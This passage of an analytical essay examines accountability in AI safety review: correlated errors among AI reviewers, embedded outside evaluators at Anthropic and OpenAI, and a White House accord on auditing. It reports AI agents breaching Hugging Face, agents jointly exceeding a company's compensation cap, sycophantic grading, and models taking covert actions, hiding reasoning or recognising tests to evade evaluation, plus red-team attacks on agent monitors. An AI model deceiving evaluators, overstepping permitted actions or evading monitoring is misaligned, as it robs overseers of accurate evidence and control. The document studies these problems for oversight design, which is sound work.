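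These laws usually don't penalize individuals, so the reviewer's expertise has little direct effect on individual penalties. It could affect how a regulator treats the company, which would affect the safety lead indirectly, through her employer. A developer might argue that its process was reasonable because two qualified experts had missed the danger. A regulator might answer that the developer had chosen two experts who were bound to miss the same things. Auditing offers little guidance on which argument would win, because regulators have published few details of how they weigh a reviewer's agreement.

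### When the reviewer is an AI system

Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of people and of other models. In principle, an AI reviewer can read far more test results than a human and has no personal ties to the project team. It is less likely to catch what the first reviewer missed if the two tend to make the same errors. Researchers can measure this overlap more easily for models than for people, because thousands of models have answered the same questions.

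Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

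*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two very good models agree most of the time simply by being right. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how it works. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of cases:

- If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%.
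- If both are actually wrong in 6% of cases, both are right in 86%, so they agree in 92%.
- The measure divides the extra agreement by the most there could have been: (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A score of 0 means no more overlap than accuracy alone predicts, and 1 means that the models always err together.

Agreement of 92% looks only slightly higher than 82%, but it changes the value of the review a great deal. With independent errors, the second model would miss one in ten of the first one's mistakes. Here it misses six in ten. A developer that expected two checks to cut the miss rate from 10% to 1% would in fact get 6%. (The measure that Goel and colleagues use also takes account of which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.)

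Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders tended to give higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier on questions with known answers, so applying their findings to a safety review in late 2026 is an inference. Models' errors could overlap more or less on a danger that nobody has written a test for than on an exam question.

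In their argument about shared blame, Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able people make the same errors while less able people err at random. It is hard to know whether this is true of human specialists, but these results suggest it is roughly true of AI models. An observer who sees two strong models miss a flaw therefore has some reason to blame the evidence rather than the models. The safety lead could use the same excuse if she had both models check her work. Her excuse would be weaker if she had read the research, because she would have known that the second model was likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

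Sharing an AI assistant can also make two human experts more alike. If the safety lead and an aviation expert both ask the same model to summarise the test results, they will start from the same summary, with the same omissions. Hill argues similarly that adding contributors to an organisation does not add independence if their systems reuse the same data or adopt the same framing. He also describes how doubts can disappear before they reach the person who decides. An analyst records a caveat, an AI system leaves it out of an accurate summary, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves. Nobody has made an obvious error, yet the executive never sees the caveat. Hill's account is theoretical, but it describes a risk for any chief executive who relies on an advisory group's recommendation.

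AI agents that work together can create further gaps. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces in which agents divide up tasks such as customer service. In one, five agents can each offer a customer compensation within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap. In their experiments, actions that were reasonable for each agent repeatedly broke organisation-wide rules. Several of the thirteen risks they list matter for review: an agent may defer to authority, two agents may seem to confirm a finding that both took from one source, and a check may go undone because responsibility is spread across roles.

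Ma and colleagues also record whether a failure occurred separately from whether a later step caught it. Most evidence on human reviewers doesn't make this distinction, because outsiders hear about failures the reviewer also missed but rarely about those the reviewer caught. When their system repairs a faulty workflow, one agent proposes the change and another reviews it. After approval, the workflow must run again and pass a new audit. A developer could likewise treat an AI reviewer's approval of a release as permission to run a further test.

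### Why a person has to answer

An AI reviewer has no career to protect, so it has one less reason to go along with the safety lead. But the GPT-4o update shows that training can also make a model go along with people. A model that has learned to please its users may well approve the work of whoever is asking. This inference applies evidence from conversations to reviews, but a cautious developer would hide the safety lead's conclusion from the model, as Elmore advised hiding the first pathologist's diagnosis from the second.

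A model also can't bear a meaningful penalty. A regulator cannot fine it or suspend its licence. The developer can withdraw or retrain it, but the developer bears the cost. The prospect of dismissal might make an employee take more care, but the prospect of a cost to the developer gives the model no reason to do so. Longin and colleagues found that people do assign some responsibility to AI assistants. If that lowers the blame on the safety lead, part of the accountability goes to a model that cannot answer for a missed risk.

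Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied this problem among programmers in *Accountability in Code Review*. In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's changes before they become part of a product, so the reviewer usually has very similar expertise. The researchers interviewed 16 software engineers, then ran focus groups that simulated reviews, first by peers and then with an AI model's help. The engineers said they felt accountable because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation. When a peer review began, responsibility for the code's quality moved from the individual towards the group. This process broke down in the AI-assisted reviews because the engineers did not feel they could be accountable to a machine.

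Of the research on felt responsibility, this study comes closest to the work of an AI developer, and it supports both sides of the argument. An author who shares responsibility with a peer may carry less of it, but the peer also gave the author someone to impress, which the AI reviewer did not. The study was small and qualitative, and it did not measure how many faults each kind of review missed or compare peers with different expertise.

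Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that organisations should worry less about whether someone used AI and more about whether anyone can defend the result. His main example is scientific peer review. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, banned AI from some of its 2026 reviews, used hidden prompts to look for violations and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with them. This kind of detection shows that a model was involved, but not whether the reviewer understood the criticisms and agreed with them. Ye thinks a reviewer who takes a criticism from a model has still done the job if he checks it and can defend it, but not if he passes it on without being able to explain it.

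Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and take charge of correcting it. He offers no test of whether they work. A checkpoint could also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A safety lead who has an hour to endorse ten thousand AI-graded test results is in that position. To hold her responsible fairly, the company would have to give her time to check a sample herself and the authority to stop the release.

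At such a checkpoint, someone could have asked the invented safety lead what the model could reach once customers had it, and which of those connections she had tested. They could have asked this without knowing anything about hidden instructions in emails.

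## Do outside evaluators and auditors change who answers at an AI developer?

Someone outside the company could also have asked the safety lead what her model would be able to reach. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* study models and safety practices and report what they find. A release doesn't need their approval, so they have less formal power than an engagement quality reviewer in auditing. They may still affect how much blame a decision maker gets for a missed risk and how much the public can learn about it.

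### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the widest access. Its team had started work at Anthropic by 15 October 2026, when the company published *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted.

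Redactions limited to narrow categories can still remove a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which gives readers some idea of what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check METR's. The redactions therefore protect METR as well as Anthropic from criticism.

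METR has no obvious financial reason to go easy on Anthropic. It takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. However, developers have given it computing credits, as METR acknowledged in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and Anthropic chose it for this job.

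Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose, has weaker independence of interest but may have more independence of knowledge. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, although it told the public that pooled or government funding would be better. Because Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, it has a reason to want AI products to succeed, but its staff may also know which systems customers connect to a model. In the invented case, they might have thought of email sooner than a better-funded critic would.

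### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

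In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the outside team and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She wanted them to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no assessment standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

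Apollo Research may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a separate rule for statements by employees. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the assessors can say so. Suppose a colleague had warned the safety lead about email and she had overruled him. If an assessor heard this from him but had no document to back it up, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, the assessor could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

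According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI can also request a delay, and it wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Even so, the terms for Apollo Research are less restrictive than those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduced contracts requiring OpenAI's written approval before an assessor published anything. OpenAI said then that it offered to pay every assessor, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results.

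Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a gap that matters more for accountability. If Apollo Research discovered that a model hides its reasoning, the public would learn something about the model, but not who approved its use or what that person had read. METR's agreement with Anthropic at least allows METR to report on the company's practices. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions, which would come closer to examining the decision maker.

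### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company promised to monitor its models and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

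The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they audit.

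Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". In the invented case they were, because the company ran its collection of prompts as it had intended. An auditor who checked only this could honestly have given the release a clean report.

The accord's signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick its own. They have only promised to use an auditor, whereas Illinois's SB 315 will legally require developers to have an audit every year from 2028.

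| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider does | Assesses risks and publishes reports | Assesses whether models subvert control and publishes two reports | Assesses whether a company's controls work |
| Who chooses the outsider | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | METR's donors | OpenAI offers its assessors payment | Each company hires its own |
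| Who sees the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions | A committee of the board |
| Who remains responsible | Anthropic | OpenAI's chief executive or a designee | Each company |

### When the outsider misses the risk too

Anthropic says that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The accord's signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In principle, then, the outside evaluator has a duty in addition to the decision maker's, as an auditor does.

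But a company doesn't control how other people will judge it. Mock jurors were more lenient towards auditors who had consulted an outside specialist, and a developer in court could similarly argue that METR's experts had a desk in the building and saw no problem either. A warning from the evaluator could have the opposite effect. Mock jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI had found, and a published warning would be harder to play down than the vague unease of OpenAI's testers about the GPT-4o update.

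The accord could make a large difference to directors. The board committee's members are supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems its auditor identifies, so they could hardly claim ignorance after a warning. If the auditor misses the danger, the directors may be safer than they were without an auditor, because Delaware protects directors who rely on an outside expert, but only if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Expertise overlap could count against the directors here, since injured customers might argue that choosing an auditor who runs the same tests as the company's own staff isn't reasonable care.

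An evaluator has much less to fear from a missed risk than an audit reviewer does. The US audit regulator's rules set out what a reviewer must do, so it can bar one who doesn't do it. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so it would be hard to prove that one had fallen short. Evaluators also have no licence to lose. Their reputation is at stake, but they can often point out that they asked to see more. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that METR's assessment of its training run has a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

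Louis Berger, the firm that reviewed the Miami footbridge, certified the design without mentioning what its review had left out. By contrast, METR's narrower scope is public, and Apollo Research has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo Research calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement. If a missed risk falls in one of those gaps, OpenAI is more clearly responsible for it, because OpenAI set the limits and went ahead knowing what no outsider had checked.

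### How much evaluators and developers share

Evaluators and developers share some of their tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scenarios that the company built with Apollo Research to test for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After extra training, one OpenAI model took covert actions in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. Both organisations warned that some of the improvement might come from models recognising that they were being tested. A model that does this could fool both the developer and the evaluator if they use the same scenarios. The two organisations noticed this problem themselves, but Apollo Research is now assessing models from a company whose methods it helped to develop.

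Developers assess biological risk partly with a test written by an outside evaluator, the non-profit SecureBio. Its test of knowledge about viruses is one of the three most common benchmarks in these assessments, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks like these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio is also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. To the extent that the chapter relies on SecureBio's own questions, SecureBio is less likely to notice what they leave out.

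Evaluators also get much of their evidence from the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned an earlier Anthropic risk report, drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of the company's internal review. The draft probably saved time and revealed doubts that a polished report might have played down. But it also showed METR what another reviewer had already concluded, and the same kind of information misled the second pathologists in the biopsy experiment.

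AI systems may add to the overlap between evaluators and developers. When two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face breach, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators who use a developer's own models to analyze evidence about those models risk missing whatever the models leave out.

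There is less public evidence about staff who move between developers and evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which suggests that the company takes the risk of divided loyalties seriously. The protocols don't show how many evaluators used to work for developers, or whether they share their former colleagues' blind spots.

Some of METR's results suggest that evaluators and developers often miss different risks. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar success at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also had three weeks. These people work in the same field as the developers' safety staff, but they found weaknesses that the developers had missed. It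 may have helped that their job was to break the systems, while the developers' staff also had to build them. A fairer test would be to plant flaws in a model and compare which ones the developer's staff and the evaluators overlook. Adding people from another field would show how much different training helps.

### Is a small pool of experts avoidable?

Developers have a serious argument for using the same few organisations. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. It asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, because it thought few people outside the major developers had the necessary equipment and expertise. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' recommendations. A lawyer or an aviation expert could not easily have made such recommendations, and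 Li's research on grant committees found that people close to a subject are better at judging work in it.

A shared evaluator can also pass lessons from one company to another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used those models. This let METR make comparisons between the companies that an evaluator working for only one of them could not.

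The drawback of sharing an evaluator is that the whole industry can miss the same danger. In a hypothetical example, each evaluator has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular kind of danger. If all six signatories of the accord hire the same evaluator, there is a 20% chance that none of them is warned. If they hire six evaluators whose errors are independent, that chance falls to 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. In both cases, an average of 1.2 companies get no warning from their own evaluator. But with separate evaluators, at least one company is almost always warned and can alert the others.

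This benefit is lost if redactions keep one company's flaw secret, because the other five then learn nothing from its evaluator. Confidentiality can also remove the advantage of a shared evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Developers and evaluators have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If such rules went far enough, the industry would still be exposed to one evaluator's blind spots but would gain little from what that evaluator had learned at other companies.

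The size of an outside team also limits what it can catch. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A team that small will miss things even if its training has nothing in common with the developer's.

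### Accreditation, rotation and liability

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic invited METR itself. Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware think private auditors will repeat the conflicts of interest seen in accounting, and that only state regulation would work. Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers, would reduce the conflict created by developers paying their own evaluators, but a developer could still choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

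Accreditation could set a minimum level of competence for evaluators, and a regulator could withdraw it. The accord leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies, so the firms under audit would have a large say in what auditors check. METR has proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Any standard that also prescribed particular tests would push every evaluator towards the same blind spots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to avoid this with a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, which aims to let readers see how a developer tested its model. Evaluators could follow it and still devise different tests.

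Rotation works in auditing partly because many partners are qualified to take over a review. Krell notes that examiners also rotate at large banks. At an AI developer, Apollo Research might replace METR after a few years. The new team would have fewer friends at the company, which would increase independence of interest, but it would come from the same field and need months to learn the company's systems. Replacing METR with a team that knows how customers use the products would increase independence of knowledge more.

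Legal liability would give evaluators a stronger reason to take care and to refuse assessments too narrow to be useful, but it could also deter the more independent ones. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A single accident causing $1 billion in losses would exceed that amount about 14 times over. Accenture could more easily afford such a risk, but it is less independent because the developer pays it.

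A regulator could instead bar careless evaluators from the work for a few years, as the US audit regulator does with reviewers. That would put their careers at stake without bankrupting a non-profit. But so few organisations are qualified that barring one could leave several developers without an evaluator, which might make a regulator hesitate.
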